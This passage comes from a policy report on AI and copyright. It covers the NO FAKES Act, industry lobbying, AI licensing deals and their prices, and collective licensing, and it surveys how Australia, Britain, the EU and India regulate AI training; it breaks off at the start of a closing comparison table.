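Copyright protects a recording of a song but not the sound of the singer's voice, so if someone trains a model to imitate a singer and generates a new song, the song itself might not infringe any copyright. Many states protect people against commercial use of their identity, but their laws differ. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual property right in every person's voice and visual likeness.

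The bill described in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) would prohibit distributing unauthorized digital replicas and selling products designed primarily to make them. Platforms would have to remove replicas, and users could object to a mistaken removal. Parody, news and documentaries would be exempt. A platform that made no good-faith effort to remove replicas could owe up to $750,000 for each work containing a replica, five times the maximum statutory damages for willful copyright infringement.

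The creative industries are most united on this bill. SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for it. Labels also support it, and a provision modeled on a 2024 Tennessee law gives them a role in enforcing the rights of recording artists they have under contract. This helps singers who cannot afford a lawyer, but it also involves companies in a right that supporters describe as deeply personal. In April 2024 the MPA, which represents the studios, warned the Senate that an early draft could restrict legitimate films about real people. It endorsed the bill that July, after the sponsors broadened the exemptions in exchange for its support. The broader exemptions also protected documentary makers who had no lobbyist.

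Technology companies are divided. YouTube, TikTok, OpenAI and IBM have supported the bill, while NetChoice, whose members have included Google and TikTok, opposes it. The supporters' position makes commercial sense for several reasons:

- The duty to remove replicas after a notice comes with a safe harbor, so a platform knows what it must do to avoid liability.
- The ban on tools covers only those designed primarily for unauthorized replicas. A general-purpose model has many other uses, so its developer would be much safer than the maker of an app for cloning celebrities' voices.
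- YouTube already has Content ID and in October 2025 began offering many of its creators a tool to detect AI copies of their faces. A smaller rival would have to buy or build something similar.
- Platforms need licenses from the labels. Universal Music withdrew its songs from TikTok for about three months in 2024, partly over AI, and returned after TikTok agreed to stronger protections.

None of this requires a company to pay for training. Supporting NO FAKES lets OpenAI side with performers without giving up much, while it argues in court that it owes authors nothing for training on their books.

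The strongest objection to the bill is that a platform risks a large penalty if it leaves an illegal replica up, but loses almost nothing if it removes a lawful parody. NetChoice and the EFF, which often disagrees with large platforms, both make this argument. Urban found many doubtful takedown requests under the 1998 Act, which suggests they are right to worry. An exemption for satire does not help much if the platform never checks whether a video is satirical. The sponsors could reduce this problem by making false notices more expensive, or by protecting platforms that wait for a court to rule when a user objects.

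The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, described the approval as unanimous, but four senators, including Ted Cruz, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. On September 30 Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), and asked whether the bill might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI images that Trump shares online. Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, replied that Congress had no AI bill that was more "baked" or "ready-to-go".

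### Who is on which side

The table gives each group's usual position. It leaves out individual companies and organizations that disagree with their group.

| Group | Training without a license | Federal right in voice and likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Record labels and music publishers | Oppose | Support |
| Film studios | Oppose, but more cautious about new bills | Support, with exemptions for films |
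| News publishers | Oppose | Less involved, exempt for news |
| Authors' groups | Split between the Authors Guild and Authors Alliance | Less involved |
| Performers' unions | Oppose | Strongly support |
| AI developers | Defend as fair use | Some support |
| Large online platforms | Mostly defend as fair use | Split |
| Digital rights groups | Mostly defend as fair use | Mostly oppose or want narrower rules |
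| Libraries and academic researchers | Mostly defend as fair use | Concerned about speech and research |

The library associations told policymakers in 2023 that existing copyright law could handle AI without amendment. They fear that a law aimed at OpenAI would also cover a university analyzing old newspapers. AI Progress, a campaign website, makes a similar but broader argument, crediting fair use for search engines and for AI's contribution to medicine. Libraries and AI companies are allies on this question, but their interests would diverge if Congress exempted only nonprofit research. Libraries could accept that exemption, and commercial developers would then lose their most sympathetic supporters.

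Workers and rights owners could also split. At the Silicon Flatirons event, the law professor Blake Reid observed that AI litigation had exposed divisions between creative workers and industrial rights holders. An actor may want the power to refuse a digital replica, while a studio may want to buy that power in an employment contract. In June 2026, SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, told a House subcommittee that "Opt-out isn't consent", according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). That principle also conflicts with a label licensing its whole catalogue to an AI company without asking each musician.

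### Money and size

Lobbying disclosures show that the largest technology companies spend far more than the content industries' trade associations. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, while the RIAA and the MPA each usually report less than $10 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic reported only about $3 million each, closer to the trade associations' spending than to Meta's. As with SOPA, the reports do not show how much of the money went to copyright rather than privacy, child safety or taxes.

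Campaign spending is more lopsided. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta committed $65 million to its own groups, which focus on state elections. The content industries announced nothing on that scale. But Leading the Future and Meta's groups mainly wanted to prevent strict AI regulation, especially by the states, and copyright was a side issue. AI companies also disagreed about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards.

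AI copyright is hard to describe as a fight between rich incumbents and poor newcomers, because there are rich incumbents on both sides. Google and Meta are incumbents in search and social media, as the labels and studios are in entertainment. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, almost twelve times what the world spent on recorded music. OpenAI, a new company with more money than most old ones, took in about $13 billion in 2025, against $94 billion at Disney. The newcomers in Stigler's sense are companies like Ross, which closed before its appeal was heard.

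A bargain among these incumbents could therefore benefit them while hurting competition. Labels could get a removal system, platforms a safe harbor, and large developers a rule that general-purpose models can easily satisfy. Small hosts would have to handle removal notices with a much smaller staff. The best test of a final bill would be whether it gives small services lighter duties, as the site-blocking bills do, and whether anyone besides the largest companies asked for those lighter duties.

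### The next Congress

Like the site-blocking bills, the AI bills will expire in January 2027 unless they become law first. Of the four senators who first introduced the NO FAKES Act, Tillis is leaving the Senate, and Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar both ran for governor in 2026, so Coons may need to find new partners, especially among Republicans.

In June 2026 the White House offered to support the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. Blackburn led the talks, but her clause on training was not among the terms reported. Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package could not pass the Senate, and it failed. The offer still shows that the administration was willing to accept one copyright-related demand, a right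 in voices and faces, in return for the block on state laws, which the AI industry wanted much more. Several technology companies already supported that right.

The White House has asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how courts decide whether AI training is fair use. Blackburn's draft plainly conflicts with that request. The COPIED and Hawley–Blumenthal bills probably do too, since they would make a fair use victory worth much less to developers. The TRAIN Act fits the request better, because it would let copyright owners learn what a developer copied but leave judges to decide whether the copying was lawful. The administration's suggestion of collective licensing might help smaller owners, but it would give them little bargaining power if courts held that developers needed no license.

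Giella thinks the bipartisan interest in AI might lead to real action on copyright in the next Congress. A new replica right or a disclosure rule seems much more likely than a duty to license training. Trump could veto a bill imposing that duty, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. But a court ruling could change the politics faster than an election. If Judge Stein rules against OpenAI, AI companies that now want Congress to stay out may start asking it for a compulsory license.

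## Licensing deals and who gains from a duty to pay

Many AI companies have bought licenses without waiting for Congress or Judge Stein. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the total at about 280 deals by April 2026. Few companies publish their prices, so most known figures come from leaks and reports to shareholders.

Both sides also have a legal interest in how these deals are described. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a running list of deals, calls the market "robust and expanding", which helps rights owners argue that unlicensed training costs them fees. AI companies have the opposite incentive, to play down the licensing market. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) reports that the AI deals Google announced with news publishers in December 2025 do not mention licensing and build on existing partnerships.

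### Prices, terms and limits

Prices are best documented for news companies. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth $250 million over five years, though The Japan Times (2024) noted that this included credits for using OpenAI's technology as well as cash. OpenAI was reportedly offering other news organizations $1 million to $5 million a year at the time. News Corp later signed a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Together, the two deals could be worth about $100 million a year to News Corp.

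Smaller publishers often get no offer. A former Google executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest.

Rob Kelly, who tracks publishers' licensing deals with AI companies, had logged 99 by September 2026 and found that training rights were becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Access to new articles would probably keep its value even if courts decided that training is fair use.

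| Deal | Reported price | Length | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | $250 million, including credits | Five years | New and old articles |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book | Three years | Older nonfiction, with limits on quotation |
| *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years | Articles and recipes, including for training |
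| Universal and Udio, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Songs must stay on Udio |
| Warner and Suno, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Licensed models and limits on downloads |
| Disney and OpenAI, 2025 | No fee announced | Three years | More than 200 characters, but no actors' faces or voices |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Three years | Articles for Meta's AI products |

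In music, several licenses came out of lawsuits. Universal settled with Udio, an AI music service, in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the next month. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) reports that Suno released its first licensed models in September 2026, with Warner, BMG and Believe as partners, and retired its older ones. Suno says it used no data from Universal or Sony for the new models. Both companies were already suing Suno over the older models, and those cases continue. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they then sued over the new models too, arguing that Suno had indirectly trained them on unlicensed music.

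The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* also ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a deal. Such outcomes are still unusual. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a tracker that listed 97 American copyright suits against AI companies in March 2026, and the largest settlement, Anthropic's, included no license for future training.

The music settlements restrict customers as well as AI companies. Suno caps how many songs subscribers can download each month. Udio stopped downloads when it settled with Universal and gave its users, who had no part in the negotiations, 48 hours to save the songs they had already made. Songs confined to Udio cannot compete with Universal's artists on Spotify, so Universal obtained by contract some of the protection from market dilution that a court might refuse.

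Film studios have announced few licenses. In 2024 Lionsgate let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its films, without disclosing a price. Disney's deal with OpenAI covered the video app Sora. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, so the largest announced payment would have gone from the rights owner to the AI company. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the deal collapsed before Disney invested.

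### What authors, composers and performers receive

HarperCollins asked each author for permission and paid those who agreed $2,500, half of the $5,000. Academic authors had less say. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its material in 2024 for an initial $10 million or more, and some of its authors complained that nobody had consulted them. It is often unclear who may sell these rights. In the talk transcribed by Silicon Flatirons, Samuelson asked whether authors keep the right to license training if neither side considered it when signing the contract.

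In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to Udio and Suno without paying the session musicians who played on them. Houghton (2026) explains in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that the union's contract with the labels requires notice and negotiated pay for a "new use" of a recording. The labels reply that the contract sets no rate for AI and that the union should raise the matter in contract talks. The lack of a rate explains why the two sides would have to negotiate, but it does not show that the musicians are owed nothing. As of mid-September, the judge had not ruled on the labels' request to dismiss the case.

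Featured artists depend on their labels to pass on licensing money. According to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026), Suno pays its partner labels part of its revenue, and the labels decide how to divide it among artists. Houghton writes that labels have also received shares in AI companies through settlements. Labels previously held shares in Spotify, and when Warner sold its shares for $504 million in 2018, it passed on $126 million, a quarter of the total, to its artists.

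Many of the societies and publishers that represent songwriters are still suing. Collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have sued Suno, as has the publisher Round Hill, which says its damages could exceed $1 billion. Sweden's collecting society, STIM, instead began offering AI companies a collective license for its members' songs in 2025, and its first customer was a start-up.

Creators generally want to be paid, but many also want a say in how their work is used. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey, 90 percent of writers said authors should be paid when their work is used to train AI, and 65 percent supported collective licensing. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, 2025) interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers and found that consent, credit and pay were less straightforward remedies than the public debate suggests. They also cite research showing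 that creators will give up some money to be credited for their work. A license between a publisher and an AI company may secure credit for the newspaper but not for the reporter.

It is still unclear how licensing affects creators' incomes. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, forecast in 2024 that AI would put 24 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Its members stand to collect license fees, and the forecast does not show how much of the loss training licenses would offset. The labels have not published how they divide their AI revenue. If the musicians' lawsuit goes ahead, it could force Universal and Warner to disclose their contracts.

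### Whether a duty to pay would shut out smaller companies

A duty to pay could harm competition if large rights owners and large AI companies settled on prices that nobody else could afford. The table compares a flat fee with a fee of 1 percent of revenue, using an invented example in which every AI company needs the same library of works.

| Invented fee | Company with $50 billion in revenue | Company with $10 million in revenue |
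|---|---|---|
| Flat $50 million | 0.1% of revenue | Five times its revenue |
| 1% of revenue | $500 million | $100,000 |

The flat fee would shut out the small company and be a bargain for the large one. A percentage fee would let the small company in and, in this example, earn the library's owners far more. Rights owners therefore have good reason to prefer a percentage fee, and a large AI company to insist on a flat one. Some real deals are flat, such as the magazine publisher People Inc.'s contract with Meta, which a People Inc. executive described as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", according to Davies. A percentage fee can also exclude small companies if it comes with a high minimum. A minimum of $1 million would take a tenth of the small company's revenue.

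Exclusive licenses and shareholdings could harm competition more than high prices do. Disney's license to OpenAI was to be exclusive for its first year. A label that owns part of an AI music service gains by refusing to license that service's rivals or by charging them more. In its answer to Universal and Sony's lawsuit, Suno accused them of trying to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. As a defendant, Suno has an obvious interest in making that accusation, and its new licenses with other labels could give it a similar advantage over later start-ups.

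Companies that trained models before a duty to pay took effect would have a head start, although part of it would fade. Models become outdated, and a law could require payment for each new one. Suno replaced all its models within ten months of settling with Warner, but it kept its customers and what it had learned from them. It makes two versions of each song and trains its models on data about which one people prefer. A newcomer that paid for every recording from its first day would start without such data.

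But free use also favors the largest companies. The publisher Penske alleges in a lawsuit that it cannot keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries and still appear normally in Google's search results. It can block a start-up's software without losing many readers. If nobody has to pay, Google can use its position in search to get material that a small rival might have to buy or do without. Legal uncertainty also favors larger companies. Anthropic could afford to settle its case, but Ross could not afford to keep operating during its own.

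There is little evidence on how many companies a duty to pay would deter. No American statute requires licenses for training, so nobody can compare the number of start-ups before and after one. Jurcys and Fenwick quote Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, who said he probably would not have invested if the company had started with label deals, because it needed to build its product "without constraints". This suggests licensing can deter investors, but it is one opinion from someone who was comfortable with the legal risk. Other companies have started with licenses. ProRata, whose search tool answers questions only from licensed material, told the Reuters Institute that it had more than 200 content partners and gave publishers half the revenue from its answers. But it is not trying to build a leading general-purpose model.

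Licensing is also only one possible cause of concentration. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing power used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $78 million. Few start-ups could have built that model even if every book had been free. A duty to pay would probably matter more to companies making smaller, specialized products, as Ross did. The largest AI companies are still fighting such a duty, which is evidence against the idea that they want it as a barrier to rivals. Their position could change if they lost in court.

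### Collective licensing and antitrust law

Collective licensing could help both small publishers and small AI companies. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective, which is open to publishers of all sizes. Yahoo pays a blanket fee, tied to revenue, to use the publishers' work in its AI search engine (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, said this would let new companies enter the market. Publishers' shares depend on how the search engine uses their material and whether it credits them.

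Yahoo's price is secret, so it is too early to know whether small publishers will earn much. A percentage fee could also be too high for a young company. Guaglione cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a consulting firm for publishers, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. At those rates, the small company in the invented example would owe $1.5 million to $3.5 million a year, which could ruin it if it was already losing money.

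Publishers who set a price together also risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree on prices. Samuelson said publishers and the Authors Guild believe they need an exemption to do this for AI training. They may not need one for every arrangement. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the blanket licenses sold by ASCAP and BMI were not automatically illegal, partly because no songwriter could sell a license to millions of songs alone. Members could also make their own deals. The Internet Licensing Collective looks fairly safe on that reasoning, because publishers can opt out of particular licenses and negotiate separately.

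An exemption would matter more if publishers wanted to refuse individual deals until an AI company agreed to pay them all. Nearly the whole Danish news industry bargains through one organization, and the Reuters Institute reports that no Danish publisher has a deal with OpenAI. The organization sued OpenAI in February 2026. In the United States, the media company IAC tried to form a group of publishers to bargain with AI companies, but the effort failed because of "conflicting business incentives", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The largest publishers can already get good prices alone, so they have less reason to share their bargaining power.

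Congress has granted exemptions like this before. The Copyright Act lets owners of recordings and digital music services negotiate royalties as groups, and a board sets rates for some services if they cannot agree. Congress also repeatedly considered a bill that would have let news publishers bargain as a group with Google and Facebook, but never passed it. An exemption without a rate-setting board or court could let publishers charge AI companies more than they could in a competitive market. The ASCAP decree is a better model for small developers because it requires equal treatment and lets a court set fees.

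## Australia, Britain, the European Union and India choose rules for AI training

American AI companies can argue that fair use already lets them train on copyrighted works. That argument is hardly available in Australia, where the law lists the purposes for which people may copy without a license, including study, criticism, parody and news reporting. Lawyers generally consider this list too narrow for large-scale commercial training, according to Pinsent Masons' *What AI and copyright means for Australian data centre operators*. Britain's law is similar, so AI companies have asked both countries for a text and data mining exception, a rule that lets people copy works for computer analysis without a license.

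A country's copyright law also applies mostly within its own borders. If a company copies Australian songs onto computers in Texas, American law determines whether the copying was legal. A country that forbids unlicensed training may therefore just push it abroad without getting its musicians paid. This lets AI companies bargain in a way piano roll makers never could, by offering to bring the training and the data centers to whichever country changes its law.

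### Australia refuses one exception and considers others

In July 2025 Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, said that fixing copyright law could bring in billions of dollars of investment. The next month the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, asked the public about a copyright exception for AI training. Writers and musicians were furious. On October 26, 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out the exception, saying in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that it would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission".

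In the same announcement, the government said it would consider whether to create a new system of paid collective licensing or leave licensing voluntary. It had rejected free training but not compulsory or semi-compulsory licenses, a distinction that became important the following year.

Even the organizations that collect money for rights owners disagreed about collective licensing. Screenrights (2025), which collects royalties for film and television, supported extended collective licensing because it would give smaller copyright holders better access to licensing deals. The music bodies wanted to keep licensing voluntary. Both positions suit the organizations' members fairly well, since a record label with hundreds of hits can expect AI companies to seek a license from it, while a documentary maker probably can't.

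By July 2026, companies including Anthropic were offering tens of billions of dollars of data center investment in return for the right to train AI on Australian work, and the governing Labor Party was split, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia AI copyright fight*. The companies also proposed a fund for creative workers. Anthropic wanted permission to train in Australia before its shares went on sale, according to So (2026) in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*.

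The companies' best argument is that the existing law gives Australian artists very little. Training happens elsewhere, so Australia gets neither the construction work nor the royalties, and a fund would at least pay some artists. But each payment could be small. If AI companies paid in a hypothetical A$50 million a year, half a million claimants would get A$100 each.

Creators replied that a buyer who dislikes a price should not ask Parliament to lower it. On July 1 a delegation of musicians and writers went to Parliament House in Canberra, and an open letter gathered more than 7,000 signatures, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors accused technology companies of offering "chump change". Annabelle Herd, who runs the record labels' association, asked the government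 to "hold the line it drew in October" (ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026)).

Two weeks later the prime minister seemed to do so. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on July 15, Anthony Albanese said companies should not train AI on Australian work unless the artist has control, including over "the price and value of their work". He added, "Anything less, is theft." He also said Australia was serious about attracting investment in the most advanced AI and wanted more companies to develop it there.

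Pinsent Masons took the speech to mean that companies would need a rights owner's explicit consent. But Albanese had promised "control", and a right to opt out would also give artists some control. His industry minister, Tim Ayres, described the dispute as "a stalemate if there's not leadership from government" (Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*), which suggests that ministers already planned to change something.

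### The two options in the leaked document

On September 15, David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) describes the document's two options.

Under one option, an AI company could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made financial deals with enough rights companies. If the law required 20 deals, the AI company would pay the first 20 companies to sign and would not have to pay anyone else. The smallest publishers would probably be left out unless the law reserved some of the deals for them. Australia's charge on platforms that do not pay for news has a similar weakness, although it at least puts some money into a general fund.

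The other option was close to extended collective licensing. AI companies would make deals with industry organizations and collecting societies, which could license a whole category of work, such as music or text. The license would cover even the work of people who had never joined. A society could bargain for an unknown songwriter whom no AI company would contact, but the songwriter would have to trust an organization they had not chosen, and the society would have to find the songwriter before it could pay them.

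Under both options, creators who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on." Her description fits the first option for everyone outside the required deals, but it fits the second less well, since that option would require payment for nonmembers' work too. Both options reverse the usual rule that a user has to ask first, and Pocock was right that the government had told the public something different.

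OpenAI, meanwhile, was applying pressure publicly. Its head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training its models in Australia unless negotiations got past the copyright barriers. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied that AI companies were using their size to remove the obligation to pay "one country at a time". He said his organization would welcome licensed training in Australia: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

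Investment so far gives ministers some reason to doubt that AI companies need a copyright exception to invest in Australia. OpenAI agreed to use an Australian data center in December 2025, less than two months after the government refused the exception, and Anthropic signed its first Australian data center deal in September 2026, with the law still unchanged. Anthropic was expected to use that site to run its models, not to train them. Companies will apparently build in Australia to serve customers whatever the copyright law is, so the exception would attract only the additional investment in training. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much that would be.

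APRA AMCOS also overstated its case when it said in a submission to Parliament that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. The claim may be true of music, but Pinsent Masons points to deals between Microsoft and the media company Nine, and between OpenAI and News Corp Australia.

### The campaign against both options

Foreign rights owners joined the lobbying in October. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and about 60 other signatories, including the American record labels' association, the Authors Guild and publishers' groups from Argentina to Poland, wrote to Albanese opposing both options and the fund. Only two signatories, an association of independent record labels and one of country newspapers, were specifically Australian. The rest were worried about precedent, warning that companies could use Australia to "launder infringement worldwide"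 by training models there cheaply and selling them everywhere.

Some of the letter is ordinary lobbying. It claimed that the plans would put Australia out of step with the United States, where, it said, companies could not freely use works for training without negotiating. But two federal judges in California had ruled in 2025 that training itself was fair use, which requires no negotiation.

The treaty arguments are more serious. International agreements give authors an exclusive right to control copying. Countries may make exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal sale of a work nor unreasonably harm the author. A rule that let a company copy nearly everything after signing a few deals might well fail that test. Extended collective licensing is harder to challenge, since the Nordic countries have used it for decades.

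The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), another rights owners' group, added in a letter of November 2 that a fund for Australians alone would break Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment for American owners. But a fund open to the whole world would pay Australian artists very little. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes separating permission to train from the fund, and basing the fund on the Public Lending Right, which pays Australian authors and publishers for sales lost to libraries. As a cultural grant, the fund might fall outside the treaty rules that govern copyright royalties, though the United States would probably still object if AI companies had to finance it.

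All 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance had by then signed a similar protest, according to the alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). In November, APRA started a campaign called "Not theirs to take" with authors, record labels and *The Guardian*, asking people to sign a petition and write to their member of Parliament, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026).

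Parliament's joint committee on AI reported on November 24. In its 31st recommendation, it asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to collect money from companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. It also called for disclosure of training data and protection against AI copies of people's likenesses. Bansal (2026) points out in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that the committee did not explain how payment would work. The committee also wanted to keep Australia attractive to AI investors. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the main opposition parties backed a new way to pay artists, while the music industry still opposed any change.

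The parties may stop agreeing once a bill is drafted, because "payment" can mean a negotiated license, a compulsory license or a fund. Even APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* welcomed the finding that creators must keep control. The recommendation covers only companies that train in Australia, so on its own it would not affect models trained in the United States.

Meanwhile, the law firm Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a possible class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal sees a conflict between the lawsuit and a payment scheme, because the scheme would allow training for a fee, while the plaintiffs would argue that training needed permission. In early December 2026 the government was still consulting and expected to publish a draft law in early 2027. Until Parliament passes a new law, unlicensed commercial training in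 Australia probably infringes copyright.

### Britain gives up its opt-out plan

Britain has allowed text and data mining for noncommercial research since 2014. In 2022 a Conservative government proposed extending this to commercial use, with no opt-out, and dropped the idea the next year after the creative industries objected. The Labour government's preferred plan in December 2024 would have let companies train on works they could lawfully access unless the owner had reserved the rights, and would have made developers disclose more about their training data.

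Almost nobody liked the compromise. OpenAI wanted a broad exception. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of silent recordings made in empty studios, and newspapers ran matching front pages. The government's count of replies, published in December 2025, showed that 88 percent of people who answered its online survey wanted licenses in every case, while 3 percent wanted the government's plan. Campaigners had urged their supporters to reply, so the survey can't be used as an opinion poll, but ministers could see from it which groups were organized.

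The campaign gained more leverage in the House of Lords, where Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member, proposed amending an unrelated data bill to force AI companies to reveal which works they had copied. The Lords defeated the government several times, once by 289 votes to 118, but the elected House of Commons removed the amendments each time. The Lords gave way in June 2025. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act only required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months.

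The delay helped the campaign, which had seemed to gain little at first. When the report came out in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it did not extend the exception. Rights owners had stopped the change but had not won the disclosure rule they wanted. The ordinary law on copying still applies to commercial training.

Publishers are now trying to show that licensing works. The Copyright Agency (2026), an Australian collecting society, told its members that publishers' collecting societies began a collective license for generative AI in March 2026, which covers only publishers that opt in.

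British law has a large gap, however. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures, but dropped the claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. Getty argued instead that importing the finished model was like importing pirated goods. The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025 because the model did not store copies of the pictures. On that ruling, a company can avoid Britain's training rules by training a model abroad and selling it to British customers. An Australian class action could face the same problem.

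### The European Union's opt-out

The European Union chose its rule before generative AI was a political issue. Its 2019 copyright directive, better known for its rules on news extracts and user uploads, contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Research institutions and cultural bodies such as museums may mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Anyone else may mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the rights. The European Commission had proposed only the research exception. Technology companies and start-ups wanted a wider one, and they got it on conditions that included the opt-out.

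For online material, the owner has to reserve the rights in machine-readable form, and the law firm Ashurst notes that there is still no standard way to do this. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture had been included in a training data set in 2021. The website's terms banned automated copying, but they were written in ordinary English, and the court was not persuaded that software at the time could have understood them.

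Even a better technical standard for opt-outs would miss some copies, because a songwriter can put a notice on their own website but not on the many lyrics sites that print the same words. An opt-out attached to the work itself, for example through a public register, would cover every copy. But creators would have to register, and most people with one published short story will never do that.

The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. The summary lists the most heavily copied websites, which may help a newspaper, but a novelist cannot use it to check whether a particular book was used. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The Act's introductory text says the copyright duty applies wherever the company trained the model. If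 that holds up, Europe will have partly closed the gap in British law by making compliance a condition of selling the model.

In Germany, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple requests. OpenAI said its models learned patterns and did not store particular texts, and that users were responsible for what they asked for. In November 2025, a week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court held that the model did contain copies of the lyrics and that OpenAI was also liable for the outputs. It found that the mining exception did not apply, because memorizing a song goes beyond analyzing it. The two rulings concern different laws and evidence, and GEMA could prove memorization for only nine songs. But if other courts adopt the German reasoning, a model trained in one country could infringe copyright in another.

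In 2025, a Hungarian court referred some of these questions to the EU Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google*. A Hungarian publisher had sued after Google's chatbot summarized its article about a singer who hoped to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot involves copying, whether the mining exception covers it, and whether Google is responsible when an answer repeats part of a news page. The EU Court's answers bind national courts across the EU, so the case may affect the law more than any lobbying campaign.

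European rights owners also want to change the opt-out itself, which remains law for now. The European Parliament voted in March 2026 for more disclosure and fair payment, but it cannot propose laws. Pinsent Masons lists a licensing fee among the ideas in the current review of the directive.

### India proposes a license that nobody can refuse

A committee set up by India's commerce ministry published the most radical of these plans in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed without asking permission, and copyright owners could not opt out. In return, developers would pay a share of their global revenue from the resulting AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a new central body would collect the money and pass it to creators' organizations. Developers that had already trained their models would also pay, which would reduce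 the advantage of having copied early.

The argument for the plan was that no company would negotiate individually with India's many small creators, who work in many languages. Start-ups would owe nothing until they had revenue. The plan's weakness was that it based the royalty on global revenue. If India charged a hypothetical 1 percent and 19 other countries did the same, an AI company would owe 20 percent of its global revenue.

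Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented from the committee's plan and favored an exception with an opt-out. Film and music companies wanted to keep the power to refuse. The Digital Creators Coalition says that the US government also objected and that India has not moved forward with the proposal. The coalition lobbied against the plan, so its description of "overwhelming opposition" calls for some caution, but the technology and content industries both clearly preferred to go without the proposed license. Nasscom cited the US Copyright Office's advice to let licensing markets develop, which came from the same report that had displeased American AI companies. India therefore still has no statutory rule on AI training. The news agency ANI's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI in Delhi raised the question of AI training under the existing Copyright Act.

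### Who must act, who sets the price and who pays for mistakes

| Design | Who must act | Who sets the price | Who bears the cost of mistakes | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
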